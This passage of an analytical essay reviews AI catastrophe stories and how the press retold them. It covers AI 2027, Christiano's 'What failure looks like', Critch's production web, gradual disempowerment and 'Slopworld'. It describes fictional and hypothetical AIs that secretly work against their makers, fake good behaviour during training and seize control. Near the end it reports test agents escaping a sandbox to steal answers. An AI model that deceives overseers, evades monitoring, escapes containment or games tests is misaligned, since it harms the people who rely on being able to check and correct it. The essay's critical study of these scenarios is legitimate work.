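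The YouTube channel AI in Context retold the story in a 40-minute video and, unusually, published a list of its changes, *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the list, the channel simplified or cut parts of the plot, such as the set of maths problems and the waves of disease, to save time. It also wanted its Sable to resemble current AI systems more closely than the book's version, which has abilities that no leading model had but that one might plausibly have within a few years. But making Sable more like a familiar chatbot also makes it easier for viewers to take the story as a report about one. The video's companion page, 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, links to critiques of the book, including the one by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu.

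### A forecast with two endings

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. They wrote that their goal was "predictive accuracy" and that they wanted readers to be able to check years later who had been right. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and his co-author Eli Lifland is a highly ranked competitive forecaster. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more fun to read. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people.

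Their confidence came partly from "What 2026 Looks Like", a forecast Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander says that someone who missed the date could mistake the forecast for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the following four years. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* and is hardly neutral, but the 2021 post did predict export controls on AI chips and models that reason step by step.

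The authors also hedged. They called their task impossible, compared it to predicting how a third world war would go, and described their scenario as one of many possible futures. In the foreword to the PDF edition, Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that "much of this is guesswork".

In AI 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses each of its AI systems to help build the next, with a Chinese rival close behind. By September 2027 its newest system, Agent-4, is far better at AI research than any human and is secretly working against the company. Researchers find suggestive evidence of this but no proof. Someone leaks their memo about it to the New York Times, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The story then splits into two endings, one for each decision.

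In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 wins officials' trust by being extremely useful. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace treaty that is really a bargain between themselves, and they build a joint successor to enforce it. In mid-2030 that system infects almost everyone with biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors.

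In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain stops relying on Agent-4 and builds systems whose reasoning people can read. A successor to these systems is superintelligent by April 2028 and helps negotiate a treaty with China, and humans stay in control. But OpenBrain's safety researchers can't tell whether they have succeeded, and a small committee has to decide whom the world's most powerful AI should serve. There is also a robot army by then, and fear of "Terminator-like scenarios" has grown. AI 2027 emphasizes that this ending is not a recommendation.

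### The year in the title

Many readers took the title to mean that the authors expected all this in 2027. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the website explaining that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year, and that their medians were "somewhat longer". A median is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened.

The most likely year for an event can be far from the median year. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5 per cent chance of happening before 2027, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and 12 per cent in 2029, and spreads the other 48 per cent thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but there is a 75 per cent chance that the event happens after 2027, and the median falls in late 2029.

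Kokotajlo's median had already slipped from 2027 to 2028 two months before publication. He has explained that the team considered moving the whole story back a year, but that this would have taken a lot of time without changing much of substance. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the medians for AGI, which for these authors means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every mental task:

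| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The press reported the delay around the turn of the year. The Guardian wrote that a leading expert had put back AI's "possible destruction of humanity". Inc's headline said he had predicted that AI "Would End Humanity in 2027", and the Daily Mirror promised to reveal "exactly how long is left". The authors objected that they had never been confident about 2027. They also complained that several papers had compared the old mode, the 2027 in the title, with a new median. This made the delay look like three or four years, although Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half. Some papers had also attributed to Kokotajlo a date that the project's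 website had calculated from Lifland's assumptions.

These complaints are fair, and Inc's headline doesn't match the story, in which people die in 2030 and in only one of the endings. But the authors concede that they hadn't reported their medians very prominently, and readers could understandably take the year in the title as the forecast.

After January the dates moved the other way. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect that in 2027 a company will be able to do better research with AI alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. They put the chance of AGI before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent, depending on the author. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately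 slows AI development.

The main reason was that METR, an organization that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up. The authors calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been under 4 per cent even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

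People who mocked the delay in January now have less reason to. But forecasts that move three years later and then three years earlier within about twenty months aren't a firm basis for planning. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

### How the dated claims have done

The authors check their scenario by comparing the pace of real events with the pace it predicted. If an event predicted for 20 months after publication takes 25, progress is running at 80 per cent of the predicted pace. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), published in February, put the overall pace at about 65 per cent. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside writer's post from autumn 2025, gave a more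 favourable estimate, putting reality about one month behind the scenario, though it covers only the first few months.

| Claim in the scenario | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The best AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | Mid-2025 | Late: 74.5% then, and 81% at the end of the year |
| The leading company's annual revenue reaches about $18 billion | Late 2025 | Right: OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
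| The leader is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | Late 2025 | Wrong: the top American companies were within about 2 months of one another |
| AI makes research on better training methods 50% faster | Early 2026 | Late at first, but by November the overall speed-up from AI was ahead of the scenario |
| China starts to merge its AI companies' research into one national effort | Mid-2026 | Wrong, as far as the authors could tell in August |
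| The best Chinese models are about six months behind | Mid-2026 | About right |
| The leading company can keep out top criminal hackers and disloyal staff | Mid-2026 | Wrong: Anthropic and OpenAI weren't yet secure against current AI agents |

One of the authors later said in a discussion at Second Thoughts that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario since the February grading. They think their biggest error was about public attention. The survey they had chosen to measure it showed no rise, but they suspect it was a poor measure.

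This is a good record for a detailed forecast about a fast-moving technology. But the authors graded their own predictions, and the ones whose dates have passed are the easier ones. They got most of the figures for 2025 and 2026 by extending existing trends, and warned that everything after 2026 was much less certain. Correct guesses about revenue and coding are some evidence of how soon very capable AI will arrive, but very little evidence of whether such a system would secretly work against its makers, or whether it would win.

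### What detail and dates do

Kokotajlo and colleagues think they learned from writing a concrete scenario. On the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* website, they compare guessing a superhuman AI's strategy to guessing the moves of a much better chess player. Bostrom had concluded from a similar thought that nobody should expect to predict such a machine's specific actions. Kokotajlo and colleagues concluded instead that a story which stopped at "it would find a way" would lose most of its value, because nobody would have to think about how companies, governments and monitoring systems would respond.

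Detail also gives critics more to attack. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* is a passage-by-passage rebuttal, reposted on LessWrong with another user's comments. Gyges objects, for instance, that a high score on a coding benchmark may not translate into useful work, let alone faster research. That is a fair criticism of a forecast that assumes it will. Elsewhere, the commenter replies that the story would make just as much sense if a different company were in the lead, which treats the choice of company as incidental. Readers have to work out which details the argument depends on, and that takes some effort in a scenario this long.

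AI 2027 leaves out superhuman persuasion. Its authors think a superintelligence might be able to talk almost anyone into almost anything, but they weren't sure, and they expected people to scoff at the idea. Agent-5 therefore gets its way through ordinary lobbying and office politics. This makes the scenario harder to ridicule and doesn't weaken the argument, since an AI that could do more would only be more dangerous.

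In *The AI 2027 Scenario* (January 2026), Steven Novella, a neurologist who writes for the New England Skeptical Society's blog, calls AI 2027 a "sci-fi worst-case scenario". He thinks it unlikely as a whole, but finds its basic elements "all individually plausible" and says nobody can guarantee that something like it won't happen eventually.

Lifland, Yudkowsky and Soares largely agree with him. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland said his team had put the probability of the motive in its plot, in which the AIs come to value things like power and knowledge for their own sake, at only about 10 or 20 per cent. He said anything so specific will be unlikely. Yudkowsky and Soares say the same about Sable's path. The admission is more awkward for Lifland, whose team was aiming at accuracy, than for Yudkowsky and Soares, who had said they weren't predicting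 the plot.

Sable's story is set in the near future, with no year given. Nobody can therefore check whether it is late or on schedule, whereas *AI 2027* owes much of its standing to the claims that came true. Novella considers the dates a minor issue. "Add 20 years to the scenario," he suggests, and asks whether that makes anyone feel much better. This is a good reply to people who dismiss the danger because the timing is off, but it works less well for policy, because twenty more years would give governments and researchers time to prepare. Kokotajlo's team now wants an urgent pause or slowdown because it expects so much in 2027. Its July 2026 follow-up, *AI 2040: Plan A*, openly recommended a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China that would spread the change over perhaps a decade, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

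By 2028 in AI 2027's race ending, people who worry about AI safety are "the butt of jokes" because none of the disasters they predicted has happened. The people joking are wrong, since the AI is waiting until it is sure to win. This makes sense within the story, but it means that a few calm years after superhuman AI arrives would not count against this ending, so readers who want to test the forecast have to rely on its earlier claims.

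### What a disclaimer can do

Yudkowsky and Soares can tell anyone who objects to Sable's disease that they never predicted it, but that doesn't answer the Lawfare reviewer, who was asking about the thesis. MIRI, where both of them work, also presents that thesis without a story, as a short list of claims about how capable AI could become, what goals it would have and what governments should do. Critics can respond to that version without being distracted by a fictional virus.

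Kokotajlo's team needed a different kind of disclaimer, about the spread of possible dates, but they didn't explain the difference between their modal and median dates until more than seven months after "AI 2027" came out. By then, many readers had taken the title as a prediction. The team could point to the later correction, but it didn't stop the headlines in January.

Even a clear label may not change how people act. In February 2026 a small firm called Citrini Research published a scenario set in June 2028, in which AI has taken so many office jobs that American unemployment stands at 10.2 per cent. Gizmodo's *An AI Thought Experiment on Substack Is Sending The Stock Market Spiraling* described it as a thought experiment that reads like fiction. Share prices fell anyway, in what Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) called perhaps the first market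 dip caused partly by "a self-published work of fiction". Investors could have had good reason to sell without mistaking the story for a forecast. It might have raised a possibility they had never considered, which could justify selling a few shares, or they might have expected other readers to panic and wanted to sell first.

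## Gradual and institutional failure: harder to mock, harder to picture

The Citrini scenario alarmed investors even though its AI only took people's jobs and never plotted against anyone. Researchers had been telling similar stories since at least 2019. In them, people gradually lose control of the world, mostly through decisions that look sensible at the time, and afterwards nobody can name the day it happened.

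Stories about gradual or institutional failure contain no diamondoid bacteria for critics to mock. They are also hard to picture, and at least two journalists changed them when retelling them.

### A whimper and a bang

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote *What failure looks like* in March 2019 to replace what he called the "stereotyped image" of an AI catastrophe. In that image, a malicious machine takes its makers by surprise and quickly overpowers everyone else. Christiano thought failure would probably look different, and told his own story in two parts.

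The first part is about goals that are easy to measure. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works. Helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice is harder, because no quick test shows whether he chose well. AI that learns by trial and error will get much better at the first kind of task than the second, so it will push institutions towards goals they can measure.

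| What people want | What an institution can measure | What powerful AI might eventually do |
|---|---|---|
| Useful products | Profit | Manipulate customers, capture regulators, steal |
| Less crime | Complaints, and how safe people say they feel | Suppress complaints and hide police failures |
| Laws that solve problems | Whether the laws seem to solve them | Make it harder for people to see the problems |
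| Investments that change the world | Whether investors think they have had an effect | Surround investors with advisers who tell them so |

In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", people notice these failures for a while and choose better measures. As the systems get more complicated, AI has to find the better measures too, and its makers have to judge that AI by another measure. Many people sense that something has gone wrong, but they are also getting richer, and educated people honestly disagree about whether things are going badly. Countries that try to slow down fall behind.

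The second part is about systems that seek influence. Training tries out a huge number of behaviours and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence for its own sake would score well, because pleasing its trainers is a good way to get influence. Testing for good behaviour might only teach it to look good. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he thought it very plausible that it would by default. He also saw reason for hope, because training changes a system gradually and so might instil roughly the right goals before the system was clever enough to gain anything by faking them.

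Influence-seeking systems behave well as long as it benefits them. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack leaves society too weak to recover if many automated systems fail at once. The influence-seeking systems now have more to gain from the aftermath of a collapse than from continuing to behave well, and one failure sets off others.

The danger is that automated systems could fail together. Suppose a country relies on ten of them, each with a one in a hundred chance of failing in a given month. If they fail independently, the chance of losing all ten in the same month is one in a hundred billion billion, but if they all fail for the same reason, it could be as high as one in a hundred. Christiano also describes a version without any visible disaster, in which military leaders give an order and nothing happens.

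The first part is mostly a story of outer alignment failure and the second of inner alignment failure. Christiano considered these the most important problems if people failed to align AI. In the comments on the post, he said his median expectation was that people would succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also wrote that any precise vision of catastrophe was bound to be very unlikely. *What failure looks like* is therefore clearly labeled as an illustration, although its title sounds like a forecast.

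### Companies that nobody can stop

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher in Berkeley, did without a villain altogether in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). His main story is about what he calls the production web:

1. Software companies sell a program that helps managers, and it soon does most of the managers' work.
2. Businesses that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all of them adopt it.
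3. The most automated businesses trade more and more with one another. Software and robots replace their remaining staff, who leave with generous pay-offs.
4. These businesses find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators can no longer follow the money.
5. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so nobody can show a court that consumers have suffered.
6. Eventually everyone agrees that the businesses are pursuing something other than human welfare. By then people depend on them for basic needs and can't stop them.
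7. The businesses use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

Critch adds oxygen to that last list, which is a poor choice because the atmosphere holds about a million billion tonnes of it, and the farmland would run out far sooner.

He then retells the story twice, with the same ending each time. In the first retelling, the engineers lose their jobs before the managers. In the second, the banks automate themselves and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. Some countries attract business by asking for less, and the others have to relax their rules or lose importance. People call for a shutdown, but their governments could carry one out only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

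A "robust agent-agnostic process" is one that carries on regardless of who performs each step. Critch compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. In the production web, competition keeps the process going.

Telling a story three times with different details is a good way to stop people from reading it literally. The forum writer who blamed the paperclip misunderstanding on using a single example had asked for something similar. A reader who thinks Critch's story is about managers learns from the second version that it isn't, and a critic who shows that banks would adapt has only given a reason to prefer the third version to the first.

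All three versions depend on the companies' goals drifting away from what people want. One reader objected that a company whose AI really served its shareholders would be just as automated and about as efficient, so it isn't clear why competition would favour companies whose goals had drifted. The objection is strong, because competition drives out loyal companies only if loyalty puts them at a disadvantage. It might, because owners need time to check decisions, and in Critch's first version the companies stop using human banks because waiting for them wastes time. Even perfectly loyal companies would serve only their shareholders, though, and most people own few shares or none.

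Critch wanted both AI systems that strongly prefer not to push people aside and rules that reduce the pressure to compete. He thought fixing or shutting down particular systems or companies would not be enough, because others would take their place.

### A state that can do without its citizens

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their civilization through small, steady improvements in AI, even if no machine seeks power. In their view, economies, cultures and governments have served people's interests because none of them could run without people. That reason disappears once AI does most jobs better and more cheaply, including artistic work and even companionship. Managers and officials who keep employing humans on principle then lose out to those who use AI instead.

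The argument is easiest to follow in the case of the state. Suppose a country raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on what people earn and spend. If one taxpayer in ten goes on strike for a year and pays no tax, the government loses $8 billion, so it would save money by agreeing to a demand from the strikers that costs $5 billion.

Some years later, AI companies do most of the work and pay $95 billion of the $100 billion. The same strike now costs the government half a billion dollars, and it saves money by waiting. If a tenth of the AI companies threatened to move abroad, the government could lose $9.5 billion, so it would listen to them.

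People can withhold their work as well as their money. Striking nurses and railway workers are hard to replace, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Machines that did these jobs would remove those threats too. People might ask the state to protect their work by law, but companies that gain from replacing them could spend part of the gain on changing policy and public opinion. If they succeeded, they would have even more to spend the next time. Kulveit and colleagues think this spillover from one part of society to another is the main reason people might fail to stop the process even if they noticed it.

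If the argument is right, governments would lose some of their reasons to listen to their citizens, but not all of them. Pensioners pay little tax on wages and rarely go on strike, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid of them because they vote. The hardest question for the theory is whether votes would still matter to a government that didn't need its citizens' taxes or work, and the evidence from oil-rich states is mixed. Several live on oil revenue and give their citizens little say. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, but it still taxes its people and needs them to work, so it isn't a clean test.

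The computer scientist David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, put the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. By "doom" he meant the destruction of much of what humanity values, which he argued could happen even if every AI faithfully followed the goals of the people operating it. The tax example does not support so high a number, because it shows which way a government's incentives would move but not how strong the opposing incentives would be.

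In a LessWrong discussion of the paper *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, one commenter disputed the claim that current technical plans would not be sufficient even if they worked, and brought up corrigibility, an AI's readiness to accept correction. Corrigible AI would help, because people could still change course after noticing a mistake. But it would obey whoever was in charge of it, and its obedience would not make a minister any more dependent on taxpayers.

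### One decisive event or many small ones

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) names the two kinds of story in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. On the *decisive* hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until something triggers a collapse from which it can't recover. She quotes Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events".

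Kasirzadeh calls her scenario the "Perfect Storm". In *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique of such accounts, Jedlička (2026) lists the scenario's components as manipulation by AI assistants, security threats, surveillance and lost trust, economic upheaval, and violations of people's rights. Each is a familiar complaint about AI, and none would end civilization by itself.

Kasirzadeh's world breaks down, while the one Kulveit and colleagues describe might work extremely well, with growing output and efficient government, but for somebody or something other than ordinary people. A government could prepare for a breakdown with backup systems and emergency stores, but these would do nothing about the second outcome.

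Kasirzadeh wants her account to settle a quarrel. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton said that his worries about extinction were different from the concerns of Timnit Gebru, a critic of the harm AI already does, and that hers were less serious for humanity's survival. If Kasirzadeh is right, the harms Gebru criticises may be an early stage of the catastrophe Hinton fears, and work on either helps with both. This answers the common charge that talk of extinction distracts people from real problems, but it also means that almost any harm from AI can count as a step towards the end of the world. Kasirzadeh lists factors for deciding when ordinary harms become critical, such as historical precedents and expert opinion, but leaves others to work out the threshold.

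She illustrates all this with a frog that stays in a pan of slowly heating water until it boils. Biologists have pointed out that real frogs try to get out when the water becomes uncomfortable. That doesn't refute her claim about societies, just as a fact about paperclips wouldn't refute Bostrom's argument. But the frog is an unfortunate choice of example, because the main scholarly objection to these accounts is that people would also react as conditions got worse.

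### Slopworld

titotal, the physicist who went looking for the science behind diamondoid bacteria, is generally dismissive of takeover stories but wrote a doom story in 2025 called "Slopworld 2035". Its AI is dumber than people. A corporation named Vastum buys an architecture firm, fires 99 per cent of the architects and offers customers a chatbot. A developer called Thom describes the apartment block he wants, admires the 3D pictures and places an order.

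The design has no boiler room. The tenants get black mould, enormous air-conditioning bills and an entrance that no wheelchair can use. But the design was so cheap that Thom still makes a bigger profit than he would have with real architects, and because of a housing shortage the tenants have little choice. The chatbot only filled in a form for conventional software, and badly paid workers in India secretly took over when a customer became frustrated.

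Other businesses do the same in medicine, teaching and air traffic control. People who protest that the results are bad look like experts defending their own jobs. Everyone relies on chatbots so heavily that human abilities decline, which is partly why AI reaches the human level. Eventually, an official connects an AI warning system to the nuclear arsenal. The system mistakes escaped balloons for missiles, and the resulting war sends humanity back to the Stone Age.

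titotal states that the story is not a forecast and probably won't happen. A long list of real events follows, with sources, so that readers can check the ingredients separately from the plot. The other storytellers could usefully copy this.

AI has improved much faster than it does in Slopworld, where progress stalls in most subjects, and this makes the plot less likely. The apartment block's failure depends less on how capable the AI is. The buyer judges the design by its price and pictures, while the tenants, who will find out whether it is any good, have no say. This is the first part of Christiano's story with a much weaker AI. It relies on neither orthogonality nor instrumental convergence, so refuting both theses would not rule it out.

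It is also the only openly satirical one of these stories. Its targets include AI safety campaigners, who attribute every accident to misalignment and predict that rogue AI will kill everyone any day now. By the time AI is destroying the world, less dramatically than they expected, nobody listens to them.

### What Vox took "influence" to mean

Vox's summary of Christiano's story for a general audience suggests that gradual stories may not survive retelling better than vivid ones. The journalist Dylan Matthews got the first part roughly right, but in the second he took influence to mean influence over people. He explained that someone starting a company needs to influence investors, and someone who wants a law passed needs to influence members of Congress. He concluded that training would produce machines that were extremely good at persuasion and would still be giving advice after a great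 breakdown.

Christiano had meant influence over anything useful, with control of the military as a central example. When a reader pointed out Vox's mistake, he agreed and said he should probably change the word. He had preferred "influence" to "power" partly because it seemed less likely to start a debate about what power is. Matthews later saw the correction in skluug's post comparing AI risk to *The Terminator*, and replied that he would be clearer about the word in future.

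This retelling made the takeover story milder by leaving out the armies, though retellings usually make such stories more lurid. The reader who had raised the matter thought Christiano's own phrasing encouraged the mistake, and that people would understand the ending better if he said plainly that AI systems end up controlling the means of force. Christiano conceded that phrases such as "lots of obvious destruction" were an understatement, but he still didn't want to put robot armies at the centre. He argued that by the time they appear it is far too late to act, and that sensible people who hear that robots will kill everyone tend not to believe it.

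The word "gradual" can also mislead. In the same exchange, Christiano said that the stage in which people slowly lose control might look brief to an onlooker, and that a robot takeover could follow within about a year. If there is a shell of solar collectors around the sun in 2050, he wrote, it isn't clear that anyone will care what happened in 2048. He had described the slow stage because it was the last one in which people could still act. A reader who finds the post reassuring because its events unfold slowly has therefore misread it.

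### Vague, familiar and too passive

Academic critics have so far disputed these accounts more than they have mocked them. Jedlička rejects two of them at length but credits both with a substantive contribution.

The easiest complaint to support is that these stories are vague. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sorts AI dangers along six dimensions, and for gradual loss of control it lists three of the six as "variable". Christiano himself says there may be no clear moment at which people agree that things have gone wrong. Critics could tell that *AI 2027* was running late because it gave dates, but they can't check gradual disempowerment in the same way.

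Making the story more specific can remove its point. The same paper draws one version as a flowchart in which capable AI comes into widespread use, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need to live. The proposed response includes making sure people's needs are met. This version is clear and sensible, but it is about unemployment, which a government could address with benefit payments. Kulveit and colleagues were asking why a government that no longer needed its citizens would keep paying them.

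A better answer to the charge of vagueness is to track the individual mechanisms with measurements, such as the share of a government's revenue that comes from taxing people's work, or the number of a company's decisions that still need a human signature. If AI took over most work and governments remained at least as responsive to voters, that would count against the theory. These measurements could show whether the risk is growing, but not when the catastrophe would happen.

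The stories also resemble old complaints about companies and machines. Christiano admits that in the short term his scenario doesn't look very different from corporate lobbying against the public interest, and that people could reasonably disagree about whether the AI systems' purposes were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Ted Chiang had already made a similar comparison between companies and the paperclip maximizer. This familiarity makes the stories believable but also easy to dismiss, because people have made such complaints for two centuries without losing control of the world.

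Kulveit and colleagues reply that past technologies replaced people in some jobs, but companies and states still needed them for others, which is why the gains eventually reached most people. AI would be different if it could take over nearly all jobs. Whether it can is a question about AI rather than capitalism, and someone could accept every old complaint about big business and still think it can't.

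Jedlička objects mainly that people in these stories put up with too much. Kasirzadeh describes feedback that makes matters worse but leaves out feedback that would slow things down, as do Kulveit and colleagues. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, labourers later smashed threshing machines, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 for rules on AI. Jedlička expects larger conflicts, perhaps between a bloc of people who depend on the AI industry and a movement of those it has harmed. He also expects events to unfold differently in the United States, Europe and China.

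Kasirzadeh's frog doesn't resist, but people do in other versions of the story. In Christiano's, there are popular movements for reform and some countries slow down, but those countries fall behind the others. In Critch's, people demand a shutdown, but governments can't shut the companies down without a civil war. Both outcomes are plausible, but neither writer tries to prove that they are likely. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped security forces to deal with any revolt.

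The historical examples don't clearly favour either side. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect. The screenwriters had more bargaining power because studios still needed their scripts, but the theory predicts that people will lose this kind of power. If both sides are right, resistance could work, but only while employers still need the strikers' work.

### From a conference paper to "Meat Suits"

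Campaigners have offered the gradual story to people who find the paperclips absurd. Eisenpress (2024), in *Gradual AI Disempowerment*, an explainer for the Future of Life Institute, mentions the idea that AI will turn everyone into paperclips, then asks whether a takeover could happen gradually. The picture at the top shows the Flash Crash of 2010, when some prominent shares fell to as little as a cent, partly because of faulty algorithms. This is a more honest choice than a robot, because these automated systems really did fail together. But the crash was over within an hour, so it fits the second part of Christiano's story better than the gradual disempowerment in the explainer's title.

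Kulveit and colleagues presented their paper in 2025 at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The general press was slower to cover the idea. CBS News published *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* on 19 October 2026, more than seven years after Christiano's post, and warned in the rest of the headline that this scenario might be the hardest to stop. A politician who wants to raise the subject can't point to a familiar example like Skynet, and has to explain the idea before anyone can support or oppose it.

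Within a day, on 20 October, Landymore (2026) gave the CBS report a lurid retelling for Futurism in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*, under the label "Meat Suits". The article correctly quotes Kulveit's point that disempowerment doesn't need a deliberate scheme by AI systems, but its headline would lead readers to assume that somebody was doing the controlling. Most of its examples are of individuals who have stopped thinking for themselves, such as students who surrender their judgment to a chatbot and hikers stranded on a mountain after following an AI's plan.

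This shifts the fault from institutions to careless users, much as retellings of the paperclip story shifted it from the engineers to the customer. It also suggests the wrong remedy, because in Kulveit and colleagues' account, a student who writes every essay unaided could still grow up to find that no employer needs her and no minister has to listen to her. Jay Chooi, whose company evaluates robots in the workplace, told CBS that gradual disempowerment was his top worry, and that many people feel powerless about it because solving it would take an effort by the whole of society.

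EconoTimes, a much smaller outlet, was more careful on the same day. Its *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) described the loss of influence as "a possible future, not a measured outcome", and set it beside an MIT study of more than 20 companies in which employees were moving into supervisory roles. That change in roles doesn't show whether supervising machines will keep people in charge of them or is an early step in Critch's story.

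## September 2026: the demand to say exactly how AI would kill everyone

A month before CBS News introduced its readers to gradual disempowerment, a much blunter warning reached a very large audience. It included no scenario showing how AI would kill everyone, and within a day people were asking for one.

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge volume of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". In his most quoted sentence, he wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the post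 had more than 150 million views two days later. By then the singer Sheryl Crow had told her Instagram followers to take him seriously.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and helped coin the terms inner and outer alignment, replied within hours that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes him as admitting that Anthropic had no plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. Hubinger added that the risk from present models was low, and that he was worried about a superintelligence emerging from AI improving itself.

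Paul Christiano, who had described the "whimper" and the "bang" in 2019, joined OpenAI's board that Wednesday. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without more robust alignment, and that "most people could die".

Coxon's argument was mostly about companies. As Stanciuc explains, he called their safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, not fake. In his view, researchers who could see the danger kept going because they feared a competitor would get there first. He thought that stopping a global race might require sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

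His famous sentence was a claim about what other people believed, and it contained the word "could". Hubinger's was a forecast with a probability and a deadline, but even with a one in ten chance of extinction, survival is much more likely. The title of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) therefore denies something neither man had said. Still, the odds themselves were alarming to people outside the industry. Axios compared the forecast to Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

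### The answer on CNN

On 9 September, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) asked, "So how would AI kill us all, exactly?" It answered that people could use very powerful AI as a weapon or lose control of it. A rogue system might copy itself, resist shutdown, cripple infrastructure with a cyberattack, or develop biological weapons "for nefarious actors". This last item confuses the two cases, since an AI that had escaped human control would probably have little reason to make weapons for other people. The list also ends with civilization in ruins, which falls short of everyone being killed.

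Anderson Cooper interviewed Coxon on CNN the same day. Coxon said that AI in its current state was no threat to civilization, but that he was frightened by how fast it was improving, according to TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026). When CNN asked what scenario could lead to extinction, he pointed to an incident at OpenAI in July.

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. Hundreds of AI agents escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. They did so to steal the answers to the test they were taking, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026), an article on the broadcaster Megyn Kelly's website, reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that the models also communicated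 through unauthorized channels and compromised some of the company's own systems.

Unlike Colonel Hamilton's drone story, this really happened, and people immediately compared it to the old stories. The host of PBS's *Washington Week with The Atlantic* reminded viewers of the moment when Skynet becomes self-aware. The writer Tomas Pueyo, in *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All*, noted that the agents had spent four days and taken more than 17,000 actions in pursuit of a narrow goal, and called it "exactly the paperclip scenario". His comparison is about half right. The agents treated security barriers as obstacles to a better score, much as the chess robot would, but hacking was not a surprising method because they were taking a hacking test.

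Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, rejects the picture of machines going rogue. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she blames OpenAI for neglecting basic engineering and says talk of autonomy lets it avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful. Melanie Mitchell likewise points out that OpenAI had mistakenly left the models a route to the internet, and that staff could have switched them off at any time if they had been paying attention.

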